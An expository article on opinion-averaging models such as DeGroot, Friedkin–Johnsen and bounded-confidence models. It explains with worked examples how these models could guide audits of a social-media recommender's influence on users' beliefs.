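# Opinion-averaging models and the audit of a recommender's influence on beliefs

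## What it means to audit a feed's influence on beliefs

Opinion-averaging models describe mathematically how people influence one another's opinions. Each person's opinion is a number, which they repeatedly revise by taking a weighted average of the opinions they encounter. The statistician Morris DeGroot published the best-known version in 1974. Later researchers adapted it to people who hold on to their first opinion, and to people who listen only to those with similar opinions. Most of this work concerns people who influence one another directly. On social media, however, an algorithm decides much of what people read, and researchers and regulators would like to know whether it also changes what they believe. Auditors might be able to use averaging models to work out how to test this.

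### Recommenders, opinions and trust weights

A recommender is the algorithm that selects and orders what a user sees in a feed. Without one, the feed would typically show posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, describe two basic techniques. Content-based filtering offers users more of what they have already liked or watched. Collaborative filtering finds groups of users who behave alike and recommends to each member what the others enjoyed. Both techniques rely on past behaviour, which creates a closed loop in which users' opinions influence what they click, their clicks influence what is recommended, and the recommendations may influence their opinions. Davidson and Ye observe that research on recommenders has paid little attention to changing opinions, and that research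 on opinions has largely overlooked recommenders.

In these models, an opinion is a user's position on one issue, expressed as a number on a fixed scale. Davidson and Ye use the statement that COVID-19 vaccinations are safe and effective. A user at −1 rejects it completely, a user at 0 is neutral, and a user at 1 supports it completely. A video or article about vaccines gets a number on the same scale. Other models use a scale from 0 to 1, which makes no substantive difference. The number leaves out a lot, including how sure people are and what reasons they have, but it allows a precise rule for how opinions change. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, describe the common framework, in which people are the nodes of a network, opinions are numbers, and an updating rule determines how people revise their opinions in response to their neighbours.

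In the DeGroot model that rule is a weighted average. A trust weight is the share of a person's next opinion that comes from one source, which can be the person's own current opinion. Jackson and Golub, in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2020), call it the "weight or trust" that one person places on another's belief. Because the weights sum to 1, *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) treats influence as a finite resource that people divide between themselves and their peers. Suppose Ana's opinion is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and her friend Ben's is 0.8. If Ana gives her own opinion a weight of 0.75 and Ben's a weight of 0.25, her next opinion is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. "Trust" here need not mean conscious respect, since Ben's posts carry weight if they change Ana's opinion, even if they irritate her.

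The trust matrix W lists everyone's weights, with one row for each person. If x(t) is the list of current opinions, one round of averaging gives x(t+1) = Wx(t). Under mild conditions on who listens to whom, repeated averaging brings the group to a single opinion.

### Influence as a difference between two feeds

It is tempting to measure a recommender's influence by how far users' opinions move while they use it. But opinions move for many reasons, and they would have moved under any feed. The relevant comparison is with a baseline feed, the one the user would have seen without the ranking under audit. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, imagine two parallel universes, identical except that the user sees the platform's ranked feed in one and the baseline feed in the other. Any difference in what the user later decides, chance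 aside, comes from the difference between the feeds. For beliefs the same idea gives a definition. The recommender's influence on user i by time T is

influence = x_i(T) under the ranked feed − x_i(T) under the baseline feed.

Nobody can read this quantity off a single user's history, because the history contains only the first term. Take Ana again. At the start of the week she is at 0.4 and Ben is at 0.8. Her ranked feed is full of posts that also stand at 0.8, perhaps because the recommender has noticed that she and Ben like similar things. The baseline feed would have shown her posts at 0.4. By the end of the week she has moved to 0.5. At least two sets of weights fit these facts:

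| | Ben moves Ana | The feed moves Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on her own opinion | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Weight on Ben | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight on recommended content | 0 | 0.25 |
| Opinion after a week of the ranked feed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opinion after a week of the baseline feed | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Influence of the recommender | 0 | 0.1 |

Waiting longer does not help while Ben and the feed keep the same position, because Ana is at 0.575 in both columns after a second week. A flat history also does not prove that the feed has no influence, since a feed can keep a user's opinion steady when her friends would otherwise have changed it.

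The size of the influence depends on the baseline, which is partly a matter of choice, so an auditor who reports an influence of 0.1 also has to state the baseline. Cen and colleagues suggest the chronological timeline, or a random draw from content the user has agreed to see. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use a recommender that picks items at random to approximate having no recommender, and call the resulting changes in users' preferences "natural" shifts.

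A counterfactual comparison can overturn a first impression of a recommender's influence. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, trained automated accounts on the viewing histories of real YouTube users. One account then kept watching what the real user had watched, while others followed only the recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched videos that were less partisan, and the gap was widest for the heaviest consumers of partisan content. Someone who saw only the users' histories might have blamed the algorithm for tastes that it was, if anything, moderating. However, the study measured viewing, not belief. The real users had also made their choices on a site that was already recommending videos to them, so their histories do not show what they would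 have watched without a recommender.

A feed's influence on one person can never be observed, because Ana cannot live the same week twice with a different feed. For a group, an experimenter can assign feeds at random and compare averages. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) sorts audit measures along these lines into associational, interventional and counterfactual ones. However, a recommender that pushes half its users' opinions up by 0.1 and the other half's down by 0.1 has an average influence of zero and may still be driving their opinions apart. Ben's feed can also influence Ana by spillover, even when her own feed stays the same, if it changes Ben's opinions and he then changes hers.

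### Exposure audits and effect audits

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising on TikTok, gives a common definition of an algorithmic audit as a systematic assessment of the negative impacts an algorithmic system may have on the rights and interests of the people it affects. This definition covers both exposure audits, which examine what the feed shows, and effect audits, which examine how the feed changes users' opinions or behaviour. Lam (2023) makes the same distinction in *Broadening the Algorithm Auditing Lens to Investigate Targeted Advertising*. In an "algorithm audit", the investigator varies the inputs to the algorithm and records its outputs, while in a "user audit", the investigator varies what people see and records how they respond.

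*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports an exposure audit of X. The researchers ran 1,120 accounts, each operated by a language model with a fixed persona, and found more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The fixed personas let them change an account's stated age or location while keeping its behaviour the same. However, the audit could not measure persuasion, because a fixed persona has no beliefs that the feed could change.

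In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) ran an effect audit with 244 people. They recorded the advertisements in participants' browsers for a week, then paired participants at random and swapped all their advertisements for the second week. People responded better to advertisements aimed at them than to their partner's, but their response to the partner's had improved by the end of the swap. A record of which advertisements went to whom could not have shown that change. The study measured interest, recognition and clicks over a few days, which are quite different from a belief about vaccines or immigration.

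The averaging rule gives an exact relation between the two kinds of audit. Let c be the recommender weight, the share of a user's next opinion that comes from recommended content, and let r be the position of that content. If the baseline feed would have shown content at position b, with the same weight, the influence after one step is c × (r − b). An exposure audit measures only r − b. It can rule out influence if that difference is zero, but a nonzero difference doesn't establish influence, because c might be zero, as it is in the column where all the influence comes from Ben.

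### Why an auditor would want a model

A large enough experiment could estimate influence without any theory of how opinions change, but such experiments are expensive, and each covers only the feeds and weeks tested. Carroll and colleagues want to predict how a new recommender would affect users before anyone deploys it, which requires a model of how users respond. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes between learning that model from data, as Carroll and colleagues do, and borrowing a ready-made one, for instance from opinion dynamics. A borrowed model has few parameters and comes with theorems, but it may not describe accurately how people respond.

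If the opinion-averaging model is right, it settles some practical matters before an audit begins, including how long the audit should run. Suppose Ana gives recommended content a weight of 0.02 each day and her own current opinion the rest. If the feed stays at 0.8, she moves from 0.4 to about 0.45 in a week and 0.65 in seven weeks, and eventually comes very close to 0.8. Suppose instead that she also gives a constant daily weight of 0.08 to the opinion she started with, which modellers call anchoring. After a week she is at 0.44, too close to 0.45 for a survey to distinguish. After seven weeks she is at 0.48, and she stays there. A one-week audit would therefore confuse a user who will eventually adopt the feed's position with one who will barely move.

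A model also helps auditors decide what data to collect. The table about Ana shows that they need some record of her friends' opinions, in addition to her feed content and her own opinions. The network also matters for the statistics, because people who influence one another are not independent observations. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) shows how badly treating related observations as independent can distort an exposure audit. The study had 556,946 hourly view counts for videos from 67 political accounts. One side appeared to reach fewer viewers when every count was treated as a separate observation, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but the gap disappeared when the comparison was between accounts.

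Finally, a model defines what pattern would count as steering. In the simplest version, a feed that keeps promoting one position draws users towards it whatever their friends think, and those who start farthest away move most. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) assumes instead that a recommendation has less influence the farther it is from the user's opinion, so the most distant users may hardly move. An auditor who is aware of both predictions knows to recruit users with opinions from across the scale.

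### The argument in four premises

The case for using averaging models in this way comes down to an argument:

1. Users revise their opinions by averaging, with trust weights that stay stable during the audit.
2. A recommender can be written into the averaging.
3. Its influence then leaves signs in the data that ordinary social influence does not.
4. An auditor can observe those signs, or provoke them by changing what users see.

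The models therefore imply which data an audit should gather, for how long, and what it should look for. Each premise may hold in part. If any of them failed, the models would lose a particular use, but this would not show that recommenders are harmless.

If people do not average opinions, or if the weights they give to each other's opinions drift, the theorems about where opinions end up do not describe any actual population, and weights estimated in March are a poor guide to May. A randomised experiment would still measure the influence of the feeds it compared, but an auditor could no longer extend the result to a longer period or a different ranking. There is already reason to doubt that the weights are stable. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and that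 they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. In the models' terms, the recommender had probably changed the trust matrix. Slow drift would be less of a problem, particularly for a short audit.

Adding a recommender to an opinion-averaging model is easy. *On personal recommendations in social networks* divides the weight in each user's next opinion between neighbours and a recommendation, and reduces to the DeGroot model when the recommendation's weight is zero. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) has separate terms for neighbours, anchoring and the recommender. It is harder to tell whether a real feed behaves like a separate term. Much of what it shows may come from the user's own friends, so the recommender may act less by adding an opinion than by changing how much each friend influences the user. If no equation with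 a separate recommender term fits, there is no recommender weight to estimate, and the models describe influence among users but omit the recommender being audited.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that when unrecorded traits shape both friendships and behaviour, observation alone cannot separate influence from prior similarity without strong further assumptions. The influence is then not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of that kind would not determine it. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, they may have become friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds the surroundings that friends share as a confounder, and a recommender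 that shows friends the same posts is arguably part of those surroundings. If a recommender's influence leaves no distinctive signs in platform records, auditors should stop searching those records for it and rely on experiments, which opinion-averaging models could at most help to plan.

Even distinctive signs are useless to an auditor who cannot observe them. Outside auditors usually have only black-box access, so they can give a system inputs and see its outputs but cannot look inside it. Cen and colleagues' audit never observes users' beliefs or decisions, which protects privacy but makes an effect audit impossible. Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that outsiders without a platform's cooperation should report only bounded, correlational findings, since causal claims require an assigned treatment. That may be too strict, because Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's help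 by paying users to stay on the feed they were randomly assigned. But they could do this only because X let users switch between two feeds. If a platform offers no such switch and shares no data, only the platform could perform the audit that the models describe, and the models would mainly be useful for helping regulators decide what access to demand.

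## The DeGroot model and when it produces consensus

In 1956, before DeGroot's paper, the social psychologist John French introduced a model of opinion averaging to measure social power, a person's ability to move the opinion of a group. In French's model, everyone adopts the plain average of their own opinion and the opinions they can see. As Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) recount in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, French stated conditions for a group to agree but did not prove them. The mathematician Frank Harary later corrected and proved them.

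DeGroot arrived at a more general rule in 1974 while studying how a panel of experts, each with their own probabilities for a set of outcomes, could agree on a shared estimate. Statisticians had already defined such an estimate as the equilibrium of a betting game, but finding it required solving an optimization problem. In DeGroot's procedure, each expert averages the estimates of the experts they trust, using any weights they like, and then repeats this with the updated estimates. No expert needs to know everyone's estimates. If W is the matrix of weights, one round is x(t+1) = Wx(t), so the opinions after t rounds are x(t) = Wᵗx(0).

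Statistical theory partly justifies this rule. If initial opinions are independent noisy estimates of the same quantity, with normally distributed errors, the best way to combine them is a weighted average that favours the more precise ones. Jackson and Golub explain that this reasoning applies only to the first round. By the second round, Ben's opinion already contains part of Ana's, but Ana treats it as fresh evidence. Economists call this kind of learning naive because people in the model never correct for hearing the same information twice.

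### When a group agrees

An average never lies outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest opinion in the group can never rise and the lowest can never fall. Two properties of the network determine whether they eventually meet.

A network is strongly connected if influence can travel from any person to any other, directly or through intermediaries. It is aperiodic if no whole number greater than 1 divides the lengths of all its cycles, where a cycle is a chain of influence that returns to the person it started from. Someone who gives weight to their own opinion forms a cycle of length 1, so one such person makes a strongly connected network aperiodic. The basic theorem is that a strongly connected network reaches consensus from every set of starting opinions if and only if it is aperiodic.

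To see why the second property matters, suppose Ana and Ben each give the other's opinion a weight of 1 and their own a weight of 0. If Ana starts at 0.4 and Ben at 0.8, they swap opinions every round and never settle. The network is strongly connected, but all its cycles have even lengths. Shirzadi and colleagues call this outcome polarization, which is misleading because neither person stays on one side. If Ana instead gives her own opinion a weight of 0.1 and Ben's a weight of 0.9, the gap shrinks by a tenth each round and both end up at about 0.59.

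A group can reach consensus even if nobody gives their own opinion any weight. In one of Jackson and Golub's examples, the first person splits their attention between the second and the third, the second listens only to the first, and the third listens only to the second. The cycles of who listens to whom have lengths 2 and 3, which share no factor above 1, so the group agrees. If the third person listens to the first instead, every cycle has an even length and the opinions oscillate. For an auditor, cycle lengths matter much less than whether the group is connected, because few people discard their whole opinion from one day to the next.

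A closed group is a set of people who give weight only to one another, with no smaller part of the set doing the same. Proskurnikov and Tempo give the general theorem that opinions converge from every starting point if and only if every closed group is aperiodic. They converge to a consensus if and only if there is exactly one closed group and it is aperiodic. People outside that group may listen to it but have no influence on it.

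Suppose Ana and Ben, at 0.4 and 0.8, now give equal weight to themselves and each other, and Carla and Dev, at 0 and 0.2, do the same. Each pair is a closed group, so Ana and Ben settle at 0.6 and Carla and Dev at 0.1. Eve listens to both pairs but influences nobody. If she gives her own opinion a weight of 0.5, Ben's 0.3 and Carla's 0.2, she ends up at 0.4 whatever she thought at the start.

Whether the group agrees depends only on who gives weight to whom, however small the weights are. If Carla moves a weight of 0.01 from her own opinion to Ana's, she and Dev no longer form a closed group. Ana gives no weight to either of them, so they eventually abandon their position completely and everyone ends up at 0.6. Real groups often stay divided despite such links, so modellers have added anchoring and confidence bounds.

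### Where the consensus lies

The consensus is a weighted average of the initial opinions. Write the influence weights as a row s, so that the consensus is s·x(0). Starting the clock one round later cannot change where the group ends up, so s·x(0) must equal s·Wx(0). Because this holds for every possible x(0), it follows that

s = sW.

The vector s is a left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1, scaled so that its entries sum to 1. For each person j, this means s_j = Σ_i s_i w_ij, where w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. A person's influence is therefore the sum of the influence of everyone who listens to them, weighted by how much each listener trusts them, so the same amount of trust adds more influence when it comes from a more influential person. Jackson and Golub note that Google's PageRank ranks web pages by a related measure. For a strongly connected network, the Perron–Frobenius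 theorem guarantees that exactly one such s exists and that everyone's influence is positive.

Take three people in a line, with Ben in the middle. Ana and Carla each listen to Ben but not to each other:

| | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Carla | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Ana's column gives s_Ana = 0.6 s_Ana + 0.2 s_Ben, so Ben has twice Ana's influence. Carla's column likewise shows that Ben has twice her influence. Since the influence weights must sum to 1, they are 0.25 for Ana, 0.5 for Ben and 0.25 for Carla. If their initial opinions are 0, 0.2 and 1, the consensus is 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.35.

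| Round | Ana | Ben | Carla | Plain mean | Gap between Ana and Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.344 | 0.536 | 0.352 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.243 | 0.349 | 0.459 | 0.350 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.350 | 0.006 |

The plain mean falls from 0.4 to 0.35 because Ben's opinion counts double and started low, although nothing outside the group has influenced anyone. Even a survey of everyone before and after a change to their feeds could therefore mislead an auditor.

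Influence weights also show how much the consensus would change if something outside the group changed one person's initial opinion. Raising Ben's initial opinion by 0.1 raises the consensus by 0.05, while the same change to Ana's raises it by only 0.025. In both cases, Carla's opinion eventually shifts as much as everyone else's, although the outside influence never reached her directly, and in this model the shift is permanent.

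### How long agreement takes

The eigenvalues of W other than 1 determine how fast opinions converge. Each is the factor by which one round multiplies a particular pattern of differences. In the example they are 0.6 and 0.2. When Ben is at the consensus and Ana is as far below it as Carla is above it, one round multiplies Ana's and Carla's distances from it by 0.6. The pattern for 0.2 shrinks much faster, so the speed depends mainly on 0.6. The gap between Ana and Carla after t rounds is exactly 0.6ᵗ here, and it falls below 0.01 in round 10. More generally, if λ₂ is the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value after 1, the time to reach consensus is roughly proportional to 1/log(1/|λ₂|).

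The group can converge more slowly and still reach the same consensus. If each of the three people moves only a tenth as far per round as before, the influence weights are still 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the consensus is still 0.35. But the second eigenvalue is now 0.96, and the gap takes 113 rounds to fall below 0.01.

Agreement is slowest in networks made up of inward-looking groups. *Networks* (2016), a survey of the economics of networks, attributes this to homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Opinions may converge quickly within a group but very slowly between groups. In the extreme case of Carla and Dev, when Carla gives Ana a weight of 0.01, the gap between the two pairs halves only about every 139 rounds. If a round lasts a week and the pairs start at 0.6 and 0.1, the gap narrows from 0.5 to about 0.47 in three months. A three-month audit would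 probably record polarization, although the model predicts eventual complete agreement.

The model measures time in rounds of conversation, but an auditor's data come with dates, and it is hard to know how long a round lasts. Wai, Scaglione and Leshem (2016), in *Active Sensing of Social Networks*, observe that people interact at an unknown rate and that outsiders usually cannot see when they do. An estimate of W from weekly surveys describes what happens in a week, which may include many rounds or none. Jackson and Golub add that the long-run results are relevant only if the group converges quickly compared with changes in what it is discussing.

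### When a large crowd reaches the truth

Jackson and Golub mainly asked whether the consensus is accurate. They assume that some quantity has a true value and that each person starts with an independent, noisy estimate of it that is correct on average. As the population grows, the consensus converges to the truth if and only if the largest influence weight in the population shrinks to zero.

The reason is a version of the law of large numbers. If every initial estimate has variance σ², the consensus has variance σ²Σs_i², which is at most σ² times the largest influence weight. Individual errors cancel out if that weight shrinks to zero as the group grows, but if one person's weight stays large, that person's error remains in the consensus. In the three-person example, the variance is 0.375σ², slightly higher than the 0.333σ² of a plain mean.

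A source can keep a large influence weight without receiving much attention from any one person. In Jackson and Golub's example, a leader listens a little to all the followers, and each follower listens only to the leader and to themselves. Suppose each follower gives the leader a weight of 0.1, and the leader divides a weight of 0.1 among the followers. The leader's influence weight is then 0.5, whether there are ten followers or ten million. If the leader gave the followers only 0.01 in total, it would be about 0.91. The leader's influence depends on how much attention the leader receives from each follower relative to how much the leader gives the followers in total.

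Indirect attention can have the same effect. Jackson and Golub also arrange people in a line, where each gives most of their weight to the person before them and the rest to the person after. If those weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the first person keeps 0.9 for themselves, the first person's influence weight is about 0.89 even in a very long line. Only one other person listens to them directly, so counting followers would not reveal this influence.

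The result is more reassuring when ties are mutual and people divide their attention equally. Each person's influence is then proportional to their number of neighbours, so a crowd fails only if one person has a substantial share of all the links. In French's version of the three-person line, the influence weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, because Ben sees three opinions, including his own, while Ana and Carla each see two. In such networks, capping the number of neighbours is enough to make everyone's influence vanish as the network grows. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) uses this setting. The long line shows that a cap is not enough when the weights are unequal.

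A crowd can agree quickly and still be wrong. If everyone listens only to one person, the crowd agrees immediately but adopts that person's error. The crowd does reach the truth when people keep nearly all the weight on themselves and spread the rest evenly, but this may take extremely long. Accuracy can also change from round to round, and *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) treats accuracy after a limited number of rounds as a separate property. In the example where the leader ends up with an influence weight of 0.5, the leader's initial opinion makes up only a tenth of each follower's opinion after one round and about 45% after ten.

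The accuracy theorem also assumes that everyone starts with an estimate. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), some people have no opinion until they hear one. The network then divides into regions around the people who had information at the start, and the weight of each initial opinion depends on the size and connections of its region. The final consensus may reflect only a fraction of the available information, even in a network that would reach the truth if everyone had started with an estimate. This model seems closer to the situation of many social media users when a new issue appears in their feeds.

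Many disputes on social media are about values and have no true answer. The condition on influence weights is still useful for these disputes, because it also determines whether a single source can shift the opinions of a large population.

### When the weights change

So far W has stayed the same in every round. Jackson and Golub themselves call this "rigid", since people do not adjust how much they trust others. If W(t) is the trust matrix in round t, the rule becomes x(t+1) = W(t)x(t). Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*, give a set of conditions under which the group still reaches consensus, at an exponential rate:

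- Every weight is either zero or above a fixed floor.
- Everyone's weight on their own opinion stays above that floor.
- For some fixed number of rounds T, the links active during any T consecutive rounds, taken together, allow at least one person's influence to reach everyone.

The network need not be connected in any single round. Ana might hear from Ben only on Mondays, and Ben from Carla only on Thursdays. *Convergence in Multiagent Coordination, Consensus, and Flocking* (Blondel, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2005) outlines the proof for the case in which everyone's influence reaches everyone else. In every long enough stretch of rounds, each person influences every other by at least some minimum amount, so the gap between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks by at least a constant factor.

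Without the floor, consensus can fail. Suppose Ana and Ben lose interest in each other, and the weight each gives the other falls from 1/4 to 1/16 to 1/64 and so on. They never stop listening entirely, but if they start at 0.4 and 0.8, they stay at least 0.16 apart.

Consensus can also fail if contacts become ever rarer. In a counterexample that Blondel and colleagues describe, three people start with opinions of 0, 0 and 1. The first listens only to the third and moves almost to 1. The third then listens only to the second and moves almost to 0. One person is again near 1 and the other two are near 0, so the process repeats with the roles rotated and each stretch longer than the last. Everyone influences everyone else infinitely often, with weights of one half, yet the group never agrees. This cannot happen if influence is always mutual, because consensus then does not require a limit on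 the time between contacts. On social media, however, people often follow accounts that do not follow them back.

These theorems guarantee very little about how fast opinions converge. When influence is mutual and nobody acts on outdated opinions, one step of Blondel and colleagues' proof shows that the gap eventually shrinks by a fraction of at least αⁿ, where α is the floor and n is the number of people. With ten people and a floor of 0.1, that fraction is one part in ten billion. Actual groups may well agree much faster, but an auditor could not use this bound to decide how long to wait.

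The consensus also loses its simple formula when the weights change over time. *Comments on “Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules”* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 2007) states that, under similar conditions, the limit is still a weighted sum of the initial opinions, but its theorem establishes only that suitable influence weights exist. Finding them generally requires the whole sequence of trust matrices, in order, because there is no longer a single W with which to solve s = sW.

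The order in which people listen can change the consensus they reach. Suppose Ana starts at 0 and Ben at 1, and they take turns moving halfway towards each other's current opinion. If Ana moves first, they converge to 2/3, and if Ben moves first, they converge to 1/3. The same two trust matrices alternate in both cases. An auditor who averaged the matrices would predict a consensus of 1/2, which is wrong either way.

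Random variation in the weights causes a similar problem. Wai and colleagues consider weights drawn afresh each round from the same distribution. The group almost surely reaches consensus, but the consensus value depends on the draws. If the fluctuations are small, the average matrix may still predict that value reasonably well, though not after a lasting change in whom people follow.

However the weights change, averaging within a group can never move anyone outside the group's initial range of opinions. If all the members start between 0.2 and 0.7 and one later reaches 0.8, either something outside the group has influenced that person or the members are doing more than averaging opinions. An auditor could check this without estimating the weights. The check is unlikely to reveal much about a large platform, though, because its users' opinions will already span almost the whole scale.

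## Models in which disagreement lasts

In the DeGroot model, a single weak link can end a disagreement, given enough time. Yet people who talk to each other regularly can disagree for decades. Modellers explain this with small changes to the averaging rule. People may hold on to their first opinion, some sources may never change position, or people may ignore opinions too far from their own. People still average what they hear in all these versions, but the influence a feed can have on them varies greatly from one version to another.

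### Anchoring to a first opinion

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, proposed a model in which people give some weight to their first opinion in every round:

x_i(t+1) = a_i x_i(0) + (1 − a_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t).

Here a_i is person i's anchoring, and the trust weights w_ij divide up whatever weight remains. With no anchoring this is the DeGroot model, and a person with an anchoring of 1 never moves. If A is the diagonal matrix of everyone's anchoring and I is the identity matrix, the rule becomes x(t+1) = A x(0) + (I − A)W x(t). Opinions stop changing when x(t+1) equals x(t), and solving for that point gives the steady state

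x* = (I − (I − A)W)⁻¹ A x(0).

We write V for the matrix that multiplies x(0). If the network is strongly connected and someone is anchored, V has no negative entries and each of its rows sums to 1, as *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) sets out. Each person's final opinion is therefore a weighted average of the initial opinions, as in the DeGroot model. But the DeGroot model gives everyone the same average, while here each person has their own, with weights given by their row of V.

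Suppose Ana starts at 0.4 and Ben at 0.8, each with an anchoring of 0.2. Each gives three quarters of the remaining weight to their own current opinion and one quarter to the other's. Ana settles at about 0.53 and Ben at about 0.67. Each final opinion is two thirds the person's own first opinion and one third the other's. Without anchoring, both would have settled at 0.6.

Lasting disagreement needs at least two anchored people who started with different opinions. If only Ana is anchored, Ben gradually comes to agree with her, and both end up at 0.4. The starting opinion of a person without anchoring has no effect on the steady state, because that person's column of V is zero.

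*Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) shows that a single anchored person guarantees exactly one steady state in a strongly connected network. For other networks, Proskurnikov and Tempo require everyone to be anchored or influenced, directly or through others, by someone who is. People whom no anchored person reaches follow the DeGroot rule among themselves.

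Anchoring also makes opinions settle sooner. If everyone's anchoring is at least 0.08, each round shrinks the largest distance from the steady state by at least 8%, so that distance halves within nine rounds in any network. In the DeGroot example with Carla's weak link to Ana, halving the gap took about 139 rounds. An auditor who was confident that users were anchored could judge much better how long to wait for opinions to settle.

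It is less clear what the anchor represents. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Relevant Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Opinion Dynamics Model*, treat it as a fixed internal opinion, distinct from the expressed opinion, which changes. In their version people give equal weight to their internal opinion and to each neighbour, so someone with four neighbours has an anchoring of 0.2 and someone with 99 has an anchoring of 0.01. This version assumes that a feed can change what users post but not what they privately think, so an auditor could not use it in this form to measure influence on beliefs.

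### Fixed sources with different positions

A fixed source influences others but never moves. A newspaper with a settled editorial line might be one, or a campaign account. In a model that Taylor published in 1968, people feel a pull towards each other and towards several such sources. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics: Statistical physics and beyond*, write it in continuous time as

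dx_i/dt = Σ_j k_ij (x_j − x_i) + Σ_m b_im (s_m − x_i),

where s_m is the position of source m, b_im measures how strongly it pulls person i, and k_ij measures the pull of person j. Opinions converge to a single steady state, which the sources determine.

Opinions spread out between the sources, as in a line of three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, with a source fixed at 0 next to Ana and a source fixed at 1 next to Carla. At each step, each person's new opinion is the average of their own opinion and those of their two neighbours, counting the sources as neighbours. The three cannot settle on the same opinion, because Ana would move towards 0 unless that opinion was 0, and Carla would move towards 1 unless it was 1. Their opinions stop changing only when each is midway between the two neighbouring opinions, which puts Ana at 0.25, Ben at 0.5 and Carla at 0.75.

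Their final opinions do not depend on their starting ones. Even if all three start at 0.5, they move apart to those same final opinions, so fixed sources can create disagreement in a group that had none. Anchoring cannot do this, because people anchored to the same opinion have no reason to leave it.

Lasting disagreement also requires that the sources reach people in different proportions. If Ana, Ben and Carla each gave both sources equal weight, everyone would settle at 0.5, however far apart the sources were. A person's final opinion depends on how much of the influence on them comes from each source, directly or through friends. Ben hears neither source directly, but half of what he hears ultimately comes from each.

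Anchoring is mathematically the same as having a private fixed source. If Ana gives a weight of 0.2 to her first opinion, 0.4, her opinion changes exactly as it would if she gave that weight to a post at 0.4 that her feed showed her every day. An auditor who sees only her opinions therefore cannot tell whether she is stubborn or her feed is repetitive. The equivalence also makes the Friedkin–Johnsen model easy to extend. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) adds recommended content to the model as one more source.

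### Confidence bounds

The third change makes trust depend on distance. People take an opinion into account only if it differs from their own by no more than a confidence bound, ε. In the version that Hegselmann and Krause published in 2002, everyone updates at once, and each person adopts the plain average of all opinions within ε of their own, including their own:

x_i(t+1) = the mean of all x_j(t) for which |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε.

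In the version that Deffuant, Weisbuch and colleagues published in 2000, two randomly chosen people meet at each step. If their opinions differ by more than ε, neither changes. Otherwise each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other, where μ is at most one half. This rule keeps the population's average opinion constant, whereas the Hegselmann–Krause rule can change it.

Both rules can leave a population in separate groups. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) recounts that under Hegselmann–Krause, opinions stop moving after a finite number of rounds, and any two final opinions are then either identical or more than ε apart. This spacing limits the number of groups. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (Kurz, 2025) states that the number is less than the initial distance between the highest and lowest opinion, divided by ε,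 plus 1. If opinions initially span 0 to 1 and ε is 0.26, there can be at most four groups.

A gap wider than ε never closes by itself. Everyone below the gap averages only opinions from below it, so nobody there can rise above the person at its lower edge. Likewise, nobody above the gap can fall below the person at its upper edge. If two camps that had stopped listening to each other merged, either something outside the group moved them or the model is wrong.

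A group can also split when nobody was isolated at the start. If four people start at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with ε = 1/3, each is just close enough to influence the next, and Kurz shows that they all reach 0.5 after five rounds. If a second person also starts at 0, the person at 1/3 moves down to 0.25 in the first round, while the person at 2/3 stays put. Those two are then too far apart to influence each other, and the group splits permanently into two camps, at about 0.16 and 0.75.

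In both versions, the number of final groups generally falls as ε rises, according to *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007). But Kurz mentions cases in which a slightly larger ε turned a consensus into three groups, because people who listened a little more widely moved away sooner from those who depended on them.

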